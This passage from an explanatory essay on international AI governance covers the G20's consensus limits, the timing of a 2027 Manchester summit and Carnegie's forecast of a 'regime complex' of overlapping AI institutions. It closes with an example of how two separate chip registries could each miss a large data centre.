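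The G20 also works by consensus, so the compact can be no stronger than its most reluctant member will accept. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He might still accept a general statement that humans should control AI, since he and Xi have said similar things. An agreement on inspections looks out of reach unless he changes his position.

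Timing is another weakness. The leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham conceded the world can't wait that long. Britain could help sooner by lending its institute's evaluators to other governments. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press, so Britain, a middle power, has more to offer on this narrow task than the United States.

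### Could several overlapping institutions do the job?

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that the world would get several overlapping AI institutions rather than a single one, an arrangement political scientists call a regime complex. No institution in a regime complex has authority over the others, and each may have different members. Climate policy works this way, with separate treaties, scientific bodies, funds and groups of countries.

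Carnegie gave three reasons to expect the same for AI. Governments need to make progress on several problems at once, and one organisation is unlikely to be good at all of them. Governments can choose different partners for different tasks. They can also begin with informal commitments where a treaty would take years or prove impossible.

Events since have largely matched this forecast. The UN has a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue, a network of ten institutes works on testing, and the United States and China have a separate channel for incidents. The Paris Call names five earlier processes it builds on. However, OpenAI, Finland and Norway all revived the search for a single institution in 2026, though Carnegie had thought in 2024 that it had faded.

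Carnegie also warned of two drawbacks, and both have appeared. With nobody in charge, institutions can duplicate one another while leaving gaps. Many bodies now discuss how to evaluate models, but none tracks chips. Dissatisfied countries can also set up rival bodies, as China has done with its World AI Cooperation Organization. Carnegie cited cyberspace, where rivalry between major powers has badly fragmented global rules.

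Overlap does less harm in some tasks than in others. Two institutes can test the same model and learn from differences in their results, and two funds can pay for computing time in the same country. Overlap does more harm when counting chips, because the total has to include everyone's chips.

Suppose an American-led registry tracked Nvidia's chips and a Chinese-led one tracked Huawei's. A data centre in Malaysia with 60,000 H100-equivalents of each would appear in both, but if inspections applied only above 100,000, neither registry would inspect it, even though it held 120,000 in total. To catch such a site, the two registries would have to measure computing power in the same unit, identify sites in the same way and exchange their totals. Washington and Beijing could agree to that without joining a common organisation, though each would still need a way to check the other's list.
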